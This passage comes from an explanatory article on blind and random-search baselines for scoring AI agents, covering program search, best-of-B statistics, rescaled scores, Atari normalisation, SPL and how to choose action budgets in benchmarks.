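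The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force program search. The method combines handwritten grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring, in many ways. It keeps the combinations that reproduce all the example pairs and applies them to the new grid. With 100 operations there are a million three-step sequences, which a computer can test quickly.

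The contest allowed three answers for each test grid, but that limit hardly restricted the search, because the program could test rules on the examples and reject almost every wrong one without using a submission. The search had no guidance about which combination of operations would work on a particular task. It wasn't strictly blind, however, because its list of operations reflected a person's knowledge of the kinds of puzzle in the benchmark.

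The designers later found that the 2020 entries together had solved 49% of the hidden tasks, nearly all by some form of program search, though no single entry came close to half. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, they removed the tasks that those entries had solved and wrote new ones that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The 2020 winner's program scored 1.6% on the new version. That score is a baseline for only one list of operations, and a program with operations chosen for the new tasks might score higher.

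## Baselines for optimisation and research tasks

Some tasks have no pass mark, such as finding the settings that train a model best, the fastest version of a program or the densest packing of circles. The agent's score is the best result it finds within its budget. Like pass@k, this score rises with the number of tries, even if every try is a random guess. The simplest baseline is therefore the best result from as many random guesses as the agent had tries.

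### The best of B random draws

Suppose a program draws B candidates independently at random, and F(x) is the chance that a single candidate scores x or less. The best of them scores x or less only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^B. If scores run from 0 to 1, the expected best is

E[best of B] = 1 − ∫₀¹ F(x)^B dx.

The expected best score among B independent random candidates depends on how scores are distributed. If every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected best is B/(B + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best rises more slowly but has no ceiling. With a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, it is about 65 after ten draws, 75 after a hundred and 82 after a thousand.

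An evaluator rarely knows F, but can estimate the expected best of B candidates by scoring n random candidates once and averaging the best score over every possible group of B. Suppose four candidates score 50, 60, 70 and 90, and B is 2. Of the six pairs, one has a best score of 60, two have 70 and three have 90, so the expected best of two is 78.3. The unbiased pass@k estimator is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. The estimate is most reliable when n is much larger than B, because at B = n it is the best score of a single batch.

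Sixty random draws have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of the top 5% of candidates, however many variables each candidate has. This is useful if one candidate in twenty is excellent, but not if only one in a million is.

Reporting the best of several runs also gives a system extra chances at a high score. *The Little Scientist* (2026) scores programs from three code-evolution systems, which use a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keep the promising ones. The three systems scored between 0.852 and 0.862 on held-out data, and variants of one of them scored between 0.830 and 0.865. The study calls the 0.865 that family's "best draw", which is a fair description because it is only 0.003 above the highest score from the three systems.

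### Score against budget

A single score doesn't show how the agent used its budget. In the bell-shaped example, an agent that scores 75 after five tries has matched about a hundred random draws, but if it still scores 75 after a thousand tries, random search is seven points ahead. Plotting both scores against the number of tries shows where the lines cross and whether the agent gains anything from a larger budget.

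The curve also needs a rule for dividing the budget. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) tests a research agent that periodically branches into several attempts and keeps the best. Its two baselines have the same total budget. One uses it for a single long run, while the other splits it across four short runs and counts only the best. Without the second baseline, the benefit of taking the best of several attempts could be mistaken for a benefit of the branching method.

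### Three tasks with planted traps

JafariRaviz and colleagues designed HillSearch, TreeSearch and MaxSatSearch so that a mediocre result is easy to find but a good one requires continued exploration. They compared ten language-model set-ups with baselines a few lines long.

In HillSearch, the hidden curve has seven decoy hills, none more than 5 high, and one narrow hill 20 high. The baseline uses 80% of its queries to sample one random point in each of many equal strips. It uses the rest to sample points within a quarter of a unit of the best point it has found.

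TreeSearch begins with six branches, three good and three traps, each of which splits into five chains. A trap starts at 2 points and gains 1 per step for six steps, then only 1 every four steps. A good branch starts at 1 and gains 4 per step, reaching the maximum of 45 at the twelfth node. An agent that follows a trap for 36 queries ends with 15 points. The baseline picks a reachable node at random, with weights proportional to e^(r/4), where r is the reward of the parent node. It is therefore about seven times as likely to pick a given node whose parent has a reward of 8 as one whose parent has a reward of 0.

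In MaxSatSearch, two-thirds of the score depends on one condition with four variables that appear in no other condition. A search can raise its score through small changes and still miss this condition. The baseline tries random settings for half its budget, then repeatedly flips one random variable in the best setting found.

The table gives the average share of the maximum reward, with the number of queries after each task's name.

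| Searcher | Hill, 36 | Tree, 36 | MaxSat, 36 | Hill, 48 | Tree, 48 | MaxSat, 48 | Tree, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
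| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 nano, reasoning | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Few-line baseline | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

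The baselines had the highest score in every column. On TreeSearch with 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.58, compared with a baseline score of 0.94. A program that picked a branch at random and went straight down it would average 0.67, because it would score the maximum half the time and a third of the maximum the other half.

These baselines follow rewards, so they don't show what a program can score without using them. On HillSearch and MaxSatSearch with 48 queries, versions that only sampled at random also beat every model. On TreeSearch, the models receive the layout of the whole tree at the start, and in this tree the good branches are the short ones. A program that ignores rewards and takes the shortest branch first reaches the maximum score in 12 queries, while one that starts with the longest scores 0.33.

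### The odds of meeting the hidden condition

In MaxSatSearch, the chance that at least one of 48 random settings gets all four hidden variables right is 1 − (15/16)⁴⁸, or 95%. With five hidden variables it falls to 1 − (31/32)⁴⁸, or 78%, and with seven it falls to 31%.

A cautious search that starts from one random setting, changes one variable at a time and keeps only improvements does much worse. The score doesn't respond to any of the four hidden variables until the other three are right, so the search succeeds only if at most one starts out wrong, which happens in 5 of 16 cases (31%). Qwen2.5-7B searched much like this, making small changes to its first guess.

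Splitting the query budget across several runs helps a searcher that commits too early. If one run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of four independent short runs succeeds 59% of the time. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting can't improve on the best possible single run, so a gain from splitting means the long run used its queries poorly. Replacing the conversation history with regular summaries also raised Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62. But the summaries listed the unexplored gaps on the line, so the software did part of the exploring.

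### Whether the designers' baselines are fair

The people who built traps into the tasks also wrote the baseline programs that avoid them. They knew that wide sampling works well on HillSearch and that single changes can't solve MaxSatSearch, while the models received only the rules. They could also see how different baseline settings performed on the test instances.

The baselines' lead doesn't depend on finely tuned settings. With 48 queries, the HillSearch baseline beat every model when it used at least half of its budget for wide sampling, and the other two baselines also won over a broad range of settings. On 50 new instances of each task, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42, against 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77 for the baselines. However, GPT-5 beat the baseline 0.83 to 0.74 on one extra MaxSatSearch instance with 36 queries.

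The bigger objection is that the tasks were designed to penalise early commitment. The results show that these models explored poorly where exploration was essential, but not how often real tasks require it. The models also had to choose each query themselves, whereas a model that could run code might have written the baseline program.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, dates from 2025 and ran with minimal reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably help, since it lowered GPT-5 mini's score in every column. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026) found similar behaviour when agents delegated 50 rounds of work to either of two partners. They usually settled on one partner within a few rounds, often the worse one. UCB, a standard rule that gives less-tested options a bonus, mostly chose the better partner and occasionally checked the other.

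### Separating prior knowledge from search

A language model can find a good solution because it searches well or because it saw similar solutions in training. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, tried to separate the two by varying how familiar the task was.

The first comparison left out most of the knowledge that could have helped the model. The model had 50 tries to find the lowest value of an unknown function, seeing only the allowed range and its own earlier results. It was compared with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that samples points from a bell-shaped cloud, then moves and reshapes the cloud towards the better ones. The table shows how many problems each won.

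| Problems | gpt-oss-120b v CMA-ES | DeepSeek-V4-Pro v CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic functions, two variables | 78–22 | 89–11 |
| 100 based on physical laws, two variables | 37–63 | 40–60 |
| 48 standard test functions, two variables | 23–25 | 26–22 |
| 48 standard test functions, five variables | 11–37 | 16–32 |

The models did best on synthetic functions with many low points, where heading downhill from almost anywhere works. They did worse when the lowest point was isolated or there were more variables. On the five-variable problems, gpt-oss-120b explored 12% of the space, while CMA-ES explored 41%. When Redko and colleagues gave models ten random starting points, the models' next proposals stayed close to the best of the ten. The models did worse than a good optimiser, but the comparison did not include random search, so it doesn't show whether they would beat that baseline.

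In the second part of the study, the models wrote GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. They used either CUDA, a common language, or TVM IR, a much rarer one, and revised the kernels over five rounds of feedback. On the harder kernels with small inputs, gpt-oss-120b's share of correct programs rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. At the usual input sizes, the models performed about as well as MetaSchedule, a classical search program for TVM. At unusually small sizes, MetaSchedule outperformed them on 65% to 71% of kernels.

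The models also reused familiar settings regardless of input size. Three values accounted for up to 78% of their choices in matrix-multiplication kernels, and such fixed choices made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than the best settings. These results are consistent with the models relying more on their training than on feedback, but they don't prove it. The CUDA and TVM tasks also differed in their starting code, and nobody outside the developers knows exactly what the models were trained on.

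### Tuning settings and designing networks

Researchers have long used random search as a baseline for tuning hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training a model. In 2012, James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that random search usually beats a regular grid. With two settings, nine trials on a 3 × 3 grid test only three values of each, while nine random trials test nine values of each, which helps if only one setting matters.

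A few years later, researchers began to automate the design of neural networks, sometimes training thousands of candidates. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested random search on this problem in 2019. On two standard benchmarks, random search that abandoned poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method. Human experts had already limited the search to sensible designs, so even a randomly chosen design was often good.

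The same question arose again in 2026 with *autoresearch*, Andrej Karpathy's set-up in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and three runs. Some methods could change only 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training program. The score is the model's prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better), which began at about 0.991.

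| Method | What it could change | Best error | Trials per run | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 289 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 568 | 56% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | Whole program | 0.9814 | 324 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 336 | 16% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole program | 0.9770 | 302 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 317 | 11% |
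| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 340 | 17% |

(TPE is a classical optimiser that compares the settings of good and bad trials and favours values typical of the good ones.)

With the same 14 settings, the agent did worse than random search because it barely moved from where it started. Random search started more trials, since a trial that runs out of memory ends within seconds, but it completed about 250 per run, compared with the agent's 286.

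Opus 4.6, which could edit the whole program, reduced the starting error by almost four times as much as random search did. Its result is better described as a tie with TPE than as the shortfall Ferreira and colleagues report, because the gap is 0.0002 and results varied by about ten times that between runs. The best result came from letting the model override CMA-ES on 30% of trials, which combined the model's knowledge of how networks train with the optimiser's tracking of the search.

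### Research agents and the space they search

An agent allowed to rewrite a program has a far larger space to search than an optimiser that adjusts a list of settings. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested both on nine targets, such as making a language model smaller or faster while keeping its prediction error within a limit. Each search could run up to 100 experiments. With Claude Opus 5, all six agent systems ranked above the optimiser TPE. The best agent system cut a model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million, while TPE cut it to 26.4 million.

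TPE could only adjust preset hyperparameters, while the agents could share weights between layers or redesign the model's memory. TPE's last place is therefore weak evidence that the agents searched better. A program that chose randomly from a list of such changes would be a closer baseline.

The comparison between agent systems is more informative. Sequential Search, which tries one change at a time and keeps it if it helps, ranked second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several systems with elaborate ways of organising ideas. Chen and colleagues also report how much of the budget each system used. With GPT-6 Astra, one system used an average of only 15 of its 100 experiments, so part of its deficit may come from stopping early. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Bruss and Goldblum, 2026) similarly found that agents working on tabular data often left hyperparameters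 untuned despite having plenty of budget left.

Two other studies separate the choice of where to search from the work of making changes. In *Arbor*, Prakriya, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 speed up the software that serves a language model. The agent had the same tools and notes throughout, and only the method of choosing its next target changed. It gained 14% when it chose its own targets, 26.4% when it was given them in a fixed order, and 30.1% when a UCB-style rule chose them. The agent's own choices were therefore worse than a simple sweep, although the order of the sweep came from an initial study of the system and the agent still had to devise each improvement.

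*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that edits a model directly with one that designs the search space. The agent that edited the model directly for 50 trials finished 0.1% behind classical search on average over four datasets. When the agent only proposed alternative components and the optimiser, TPE, chose among them, the result was 1.3% better than classical search over the standard settings. The agent supplied useful ideas but was no better than the optimiser at deciding which to test.

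### Code evolution and repeated sampling

Code-evolution systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have found new mathematical results, but a good result doesn't show that the evolutionary search was necessary. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that running the same agents several times and keeping the best result can raise the score without changing their design. The natural control is to ask the same language model for many programs, without evolving them, and keep the best.

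*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two such controls. Independent sampling asks the model for each program from scratch and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Like the retry baselines for coding, these controls are not blind.

On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat the evolution system ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so individual wins are uncertain. On ten programming problems in which each method wrote 50 programs, both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat the specialised system AIDE in six and independent sampling beat it in only two, so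 seeing earlier programs evidently helped in these competitions.

The simple methods fell well short of AlphaEvolve on one problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Both controls found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

Details outside the search method, such as the prompt and the problem statement, often mattered more than the method. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower is better, every method reached 0.3521, and then 0.3482 after the researchers restated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions.

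Noisy scoring can also make the best of B candidates look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds, programs that combine several model calls, to answer competition maths questions. The chosen scaffolds scored over 10 percentage points lower on the test questions than on the questions used to select them. Simple majority voting dropped only about 5 points between the same two sets, so harder test questions explain only part of the scaffolds' drop. If each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of 50 equally good scaffolds will appear about 4.5 points better than it is. To reduce this error, the researchers retest the top fifth of candidates more thoroughly before choosing a winner. With that step, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

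## Scoring an agent relative to the baseline

A rescaled score measures how far an agent has got from the floor towards the best possible result:

rescaled score = (agent − floor) / (maximum − floor).

The score is 0 for an agent that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect agent, so it depends heavily on which baseline is used. On the 400-cell grid, an ideal sweep finds the target 75% of the time and a random searcher finds it 53% of the time. An agent that finds it 80% of the time scores (80 − 75)/(100 − 75) = 0.20 relative to the sweep and (80 − 53)/(100 − 53) = 0.57 relative to the random searcher.

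Suppose every episode is a pass or a fail, and an agent works out where the target is in a share k of episodes and sweeps in the rest. Its success rate is k + (1 − k) × floor, and solving for k gives the rescaled score. The agent at 80% therefore does as well as one that works out where the target is in a fifth of episodes and sweeps in the rest.

### Negative values and noisy floors

A rescaled score below zero means the agent did worse than the floor, but it may still have some skill. For example, an agent that knows the answer in a fifth of episodes and searches at random in the rest succeeds 62% of the time, which gives it a rescaled score of −0.50 against the sweep.

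Poor recognition can also push a score below zero. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that look for named objects in scanned homes. A frontier explorer that received the true object labels succeeded in 96% of episodes. The researchers' own system, which had to recognise objects from images, succeeded in 69.6%, for a rescaled score of −6.6. When the same system received the true labels and distances, it succeeded in 91.6%, so most of the gap came from perception.

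The same study shows why the maximum needs checking. The 96% comes from a corrected version of the benchmark. The official scoring gave the explorer only 72%, because it rejected correct objects labelled with a synonym, such as a couch labelled "sofa". An evaluator who assumed a maximum of 100% would have penalised agents for these labels.

Rescaling also magnifies random error, because it divides by the difference between the baseline score and the maximum score. If the agent succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and the baseline sweep in 75 of 100, the rescaled score of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.21. Running the sweep for 10,000 episodes lowers the standard error to 0.16. Lowering it to 0.05 would also require about 1,000 agent episodes.

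Evaluators shouldn't replace negative values with zero before averaging. If an agent truly matches the floor on every task and its measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, this replacement raises its expected average from 0 to about 0.08.

### Lessons from Atari

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the Atari platform, tried several ways to put games on one scale. The simplest was to divide each score by the random agent's. On Freeway, where random play scores close to zero, programs that earned 10 to 20 points had normalized scores in the thousands. On Asteroids, no learning program had a normalized score above 1.

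A second method scaled an agent's score by the range of scores from 37 trivial agents. One acted at random, 18 each repeated a single action, and 18 did so 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. A score of 1 matches the best trivial agent, which is a much stricter test than matching random play. On Seaquest, one learning program averaged 422 points and the random agent averaged 108, but another trivial agent scored 451. On Asterix, repeating one action earned 650 points, more than a human beginner's 620.

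Researchers later settled on the human-normalised score introduced in the 2015 DQN paper. It assigns 0 to the random agent and 1 to a professional game tester. Some papers, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), take the absolute value of the difference between the human and random scores. Otherwise, better play would lower the result in any game where the human did worse than the random agent.

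When random play is the baseline, a program can get credit without understanding the game. The 2015 reference scores for Asterix are 210 for random play and 8,503 for the human. On that scale, the Brute's 6,909 points become 0.81 and DQN's 3,501 become 0.40. If the Brute's score were the baseline instead, DQN would score −2.1. These figures are approximate because the 2015 tests used different rules.

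Researchers still reuse those reference scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats them as constants instead of measuring random play again. This saves work but is risky when the rules change. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that in easy games, where a good agent never dies, a 30-minute limit gives six times the score of a 5-minute limit.

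Toromanoff and colleagues also showed how much a score depends on the upper reference. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median score of about 200% of the human tester's level. When they used human world records as the upper reference, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two of 58 games.

### Averaging over tasks

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have a floor of 90% and the other half a floor of 10%. One agent scores 95% and 10% on the two halves, and another scores 90% and 55%. If the evaluator rescales each half and then averages, both agents score 0.25. If the evaluator averages the raw scores first and then rescales against the average floor of 50%, the agents score 0.05 and 0.45.

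The second method weights each task by the distance between its floor and its maximum. It is the safer default for pass-or-fail benchmarks, because tasks that blind search nearly always solves provide little information about an agent and have noisy rescaled scores. With the first method, an agent at 80% on a task with a floor of 95% scores −3, enough to cancel perfect results on three other tasks.

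On Atari, where scores have no fixed ceiling, the outliers were usually high. On Zaxxon, one program scored about 1,700 times as much as the best trivial agent, and this single game made the program look far better than its rivals on average. The median avoids this problem, but it can ignore failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median.

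The median is also noisy. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement about 100. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of results and averages the rest. They also recommend confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each task and recalculates the average. An evaluator who uses this method for rescaled scores should resample the baseline's runs too.

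The interquartile mean can also mislead, because it ignores the top and bottom quarters of scores. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that it tends to drop the same games every time, such as Boxing and Krull at the top. If an agent solves 20% of tasks perfectly and matches the floor on the rest, its interquartile mean is zero, although its ordinary mean is 0.20. A chart of the share of tasks on which the agent exceeds each rescaled score would show both the solved tasks and those at the floor.

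### Success weighted by path length

A different way to deal with blind search is to reward speed. The best-known example is SPL, the efficiency measure from the earlier navigation results. Its full name is success weighted by path length, and Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, defined it as

SPL = average of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ).

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and p is the length of the robot's route. A robot scores 0.5 if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary, or if it takes the shortest route but succeeds only half the time. Anderson and colleagues also required the robot to declare that it had finished.

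*MOPA* (Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues, 2023) compared simple search rules with a learned exploration policy on success rate and on SPL, which weights success by path efficiency. A robot had to find three objects in order within 2,500 steps, and wrongly declaring an object found ended the episode. With perfect object recognition, a robot that headed for random points on its map succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 76% for the learned policy and 72% for a frontier explorer. Their SPL scores were 37%, 35% and 33%, respectively. The random rule's SPL was less than half its success rate, but it still ranked first.

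An evaluator therefore still has to compare an agent's SPL with a blind searcher's. *LGR* (2025) does this for a search that uses a language model to choose between frontiers. The guided search's SPL was 0.426, 0.359 and 0.335 in three buildings, against 0.366, 0.328 and 0.324 for random choices. If scores are rescaled so that random choice gets 0 and a perfect SPL gets 1, the guided search gets 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02. These rescaled scores understate the robot's skill, because a robot that doesn't know where an object is can't expect to take the shortest route to it. Liu and colleagues left SPL out of their main results for this reason.

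Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) describe other weaknesses of SPL in *ObjectNav Revisited*. SPL doesn't count turning on the spot, so a robot can look in every direction at each stop without lowering its score. They also warn against comparing SPL across datasets with different route lengths, because a small detour lowers the score more on a short route. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) addresses the first problem by using time instead of distance.

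Measurement errors can raise the score too. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark, the software records the agent's position about once a second, so it can miss detours.

Benchmarks outside navigation use similar ratios. *DataClawBench* (2026), which tests financial data analysis, divides the number of steps in a reference solution by the number the agent took, but only for correct answers. An agent that solves only the easiest tasks may therefore look efficient. SPL avoids this by counting failures as zero.

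### What an efficiency score does to a sweep

Suppose a sweep's finding time, T, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to N, and its budget is large enough to cover the whole space. The reference time, h, is the same in every episode. A linear efficiency score is 1 if T is at most h, and h/T otherwise.

The sweep finishes within the reference time with probability h/N. The average over the remaining times adds

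(1/N) ∫ₕᴺ (h/t) dt = (h/N) ln(N/h),

so its average score is (h/N)(1 + ln(N/h)).

If the benchmark squares the ratio, as ARC-AGI-3 does, the second part becomes

(1/N) ∫ₕᴺ (h/t)² dt = h/N − (h/N)²,

and the average is 2h/N − (h/N)². With h = 10 and N = 400, the sweep always succeeds but scores only 11.7% on the linear scale and 4.9% on the squared one.

Most of the sweep's squared score comes from lucky early finds. Stopping the sweep after 50 steps cuts its success rate from 100% to 12.5%, but its squared score only from 4.9% to 4.5%.

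Squaring can therefore favour luck over consistency. An agent that always finds the target in 50 steps has a squared score of 4%, which is lower than the sweep's, although the sweep takes 200 steps on average. On the linear scale, the agent scores 20% and the sweep 11.7%. An evaluator who uses a squared score should also report success rates and average times.

These formulas assume that the reference time doesn't depend on where the target is. In a straight corridor with the agent at one end, walking forward is both a sweep and the shortest route, so the sweep's SPL is 100%. In real buildings, a blind searcher also tends to find nearby targets first, so its SPL may be higher than the formulas predict.

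### Choosing a remedy

If a benchmark has a high baseline score, its designer can cut the action budget, enlarge the search space, penalize failed attempts, weight scores by efficiency or add randomness. To compare these remedies, suppose the target is in one of 400 places, an exhaustive search checks one place per action, and the budget is 400 actions. A skilled agent uses 30 actions to learn the rules and 10 to reach the target.

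| Change | Sweep | Skilled agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Budget of 50 actions | 12.5% | 100% |
| Budget of 35 actions | 9% | 0% |
| 1,600 places, with a target 20 actions away | 25% | 100% |
| 0.005 points off for each failed try | about 0% | 85% if experiments count as tries, 100% if not |
| Linear efficiency, reference of 10 actions | 11.7% | 25% |
| Linear efficiency, reference of 40 actions | 33% | 100% |
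| Squared efficiency, reference of 10 actions | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Squared efficiency, reference of 40 actions | 19% | 100% |
| A quarter of actions fail at random | 75% | 100% |

Reducing the budget is the easiest change and often the most effective. It doesn't affect exploration until the budget falls below what the skilled agent needs, and then the agent fails completely, so the designer has to know how much exploration the task requires.

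A larger space gives agents room to explore, but it makes the task longer for all of them. Adding wrong candidates may barely affect a skilled agent's performance. Raychaudhuri and colleagues' robot, which used a learned object detector, succeeded 38% of the time with extra objects in the building and 39% without them.

Penalizing failed tries can reduce blind search's average score to zero. If a success earns one point, a sweep that may try B of N candidates scores zero on average when each failure loses 1/(N − (B + 1)/2) points. For ten drawers and eight openings, this is 0.18 points. But a penalty can also discourage exploration. In 2012, doing nothing was the best policy tested on the Atari games Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, because playing badly lost points. In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues reported that learning agents still ended up not serving in Tennis. Designers should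 penalize wrong answers but not experiments that help the agent learn.

**Efficiency weighting** lowers the baseline's score while still letting slow agents finish. Its fairness depends on the reference number of actions. If the reference is 10, the skilled agent loses credit for its 30 experiments. A reference of 40 allows for them, but it also raises the sweep's squared score from 4.9% to 19%.

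As another solution, Anderson and colleagues suggest letting the agent explore for a limited distance before the scored episode begins. Testing it after 500 metres, then after 1,000, would show how much it gains from exploring. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) instead divides exploration into effective and wasted parts. Because that division depends on the final reward, careful exploration can count as wasted if the agent later fails for another reason.

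Added randomness mainly hinders programs that replay memorised actions. For a sweep with a single attempt, it has an effect similar to reducing the budget. It also slows exploration, because one failed experiment no longer proves that an action is useless.

Machado and colleagues designed sticky actions to leave a game's difficulty unchanged for agents that don't rely on determinism. But Castro and colleagues found that sticky actions usually lowered scores, although Rainbow still beat DQN. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions and other stricter rules, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the world-record level.

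### Choosing the budget

A designer can choose a budget in five steps:

1. Decide how high a floor is tolerable. Rescaling multiplies errors in the agent's success rate by 1/(1 − floor), which is 1.1 for a floor of 10%, 2 for 50% and 10 for 90%.
2. Solve for the coverage ratio, C, using the strongest blind searcher. For a perfect sweep, C equals the floor. The random search formula gives C = −ln(1 − floor), which is 0.69 for a floor of 50%. A sweep with that budget would succeed 69% of the time.
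3. Convert C into a budget of C × N tries, or a path of length C × area/W for a moving searcher.
4. Run the blind searchers and measure the real floor.
5. Check that capable agents can still succeed. A script that knows the target's location shows whether the budget allows enough movement. People or strong agents who don't know the location show whether it also allows enough exploration.

The last step can rule out a budget that looks reasonable. On the 20 × 20 grid with a view three cells wide, a floor of 10% allows only 12 moves. Even an agent given the target's location could reach only about a quarter of the cells in 12 moves. Reaching the farthest cell takes 37 moves, and a sweep of that length sees 27% of the grid.

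The designer has to change the environment, because cutting the budget can't solve this problem. If the agent sees only its own cell, a sweep covers 9.5% of the grid in 37 moves. If the view stays three cells wide and the grid grows to 60 × 60, the farthest cell is 117 moves away and a sweep covers 9.7% of the grid in that many moves. Either change keeps every target within reach, but the designer still has to test whether agents have enough moves to work out where to go.

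For an efficiency score, the designer can instead solve the sweep formulas for N, the size of the space. To keep a full sweep's average score below 5%, N must be at least about 40 times the reference time if the score is squared, or about 115 times if it is linear.

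## Reporting baselines and checking capability claims

Readers can compare an agent's score with the floor only if the evaluator publishes the floor, and benchmark developers rarely seem to do so. The evidence for this is limited, because only one of three reviews of benchmark quality published a count of trivial baselines.

In that review, Zhu and colleagues graded ten popular agent benchmarks against their own checklist. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, came with results for a trivial agent. That agent was a search engine, which isn't blind because it uses the words of the question. Six of the ten benchmarks had a non-AI baseline, which was always human performance. A human score can't replace a trivial baseline. If people find 90% of hidden items, an agent finds 92%, and a sweep finds 95%, the agent looks superhuman when compared only with people, even though it does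 worse than the sweep.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, including whether the developers report how well random performance scores. The paper doesn't say how many benchmarks met this criterion. All criteria count equally, so a benchmark that omits the random score loses only about one of the 15 points available for its design.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts recorded whether each paper gave a human baseline but not whether it gave a random baseline, even though 40% of the benchmarks included multiple-choice questions.

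| Review | Benchmarks | Random or trivial baseline | Human baseline | Repeat runs or statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 24 | no count | no count | 10 |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 | not examined | about a third | 16% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Despite these gaps, researchers mostly treat a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. Bean and colleagues' reviewers found that the claims in 435 papers matched the papers' own definitions of what they were measuring, while those in 18 did not. But only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what they had defined. Overclaiming therefore seems to come less from stretching a definition than from assuming that the task tests what was defined.

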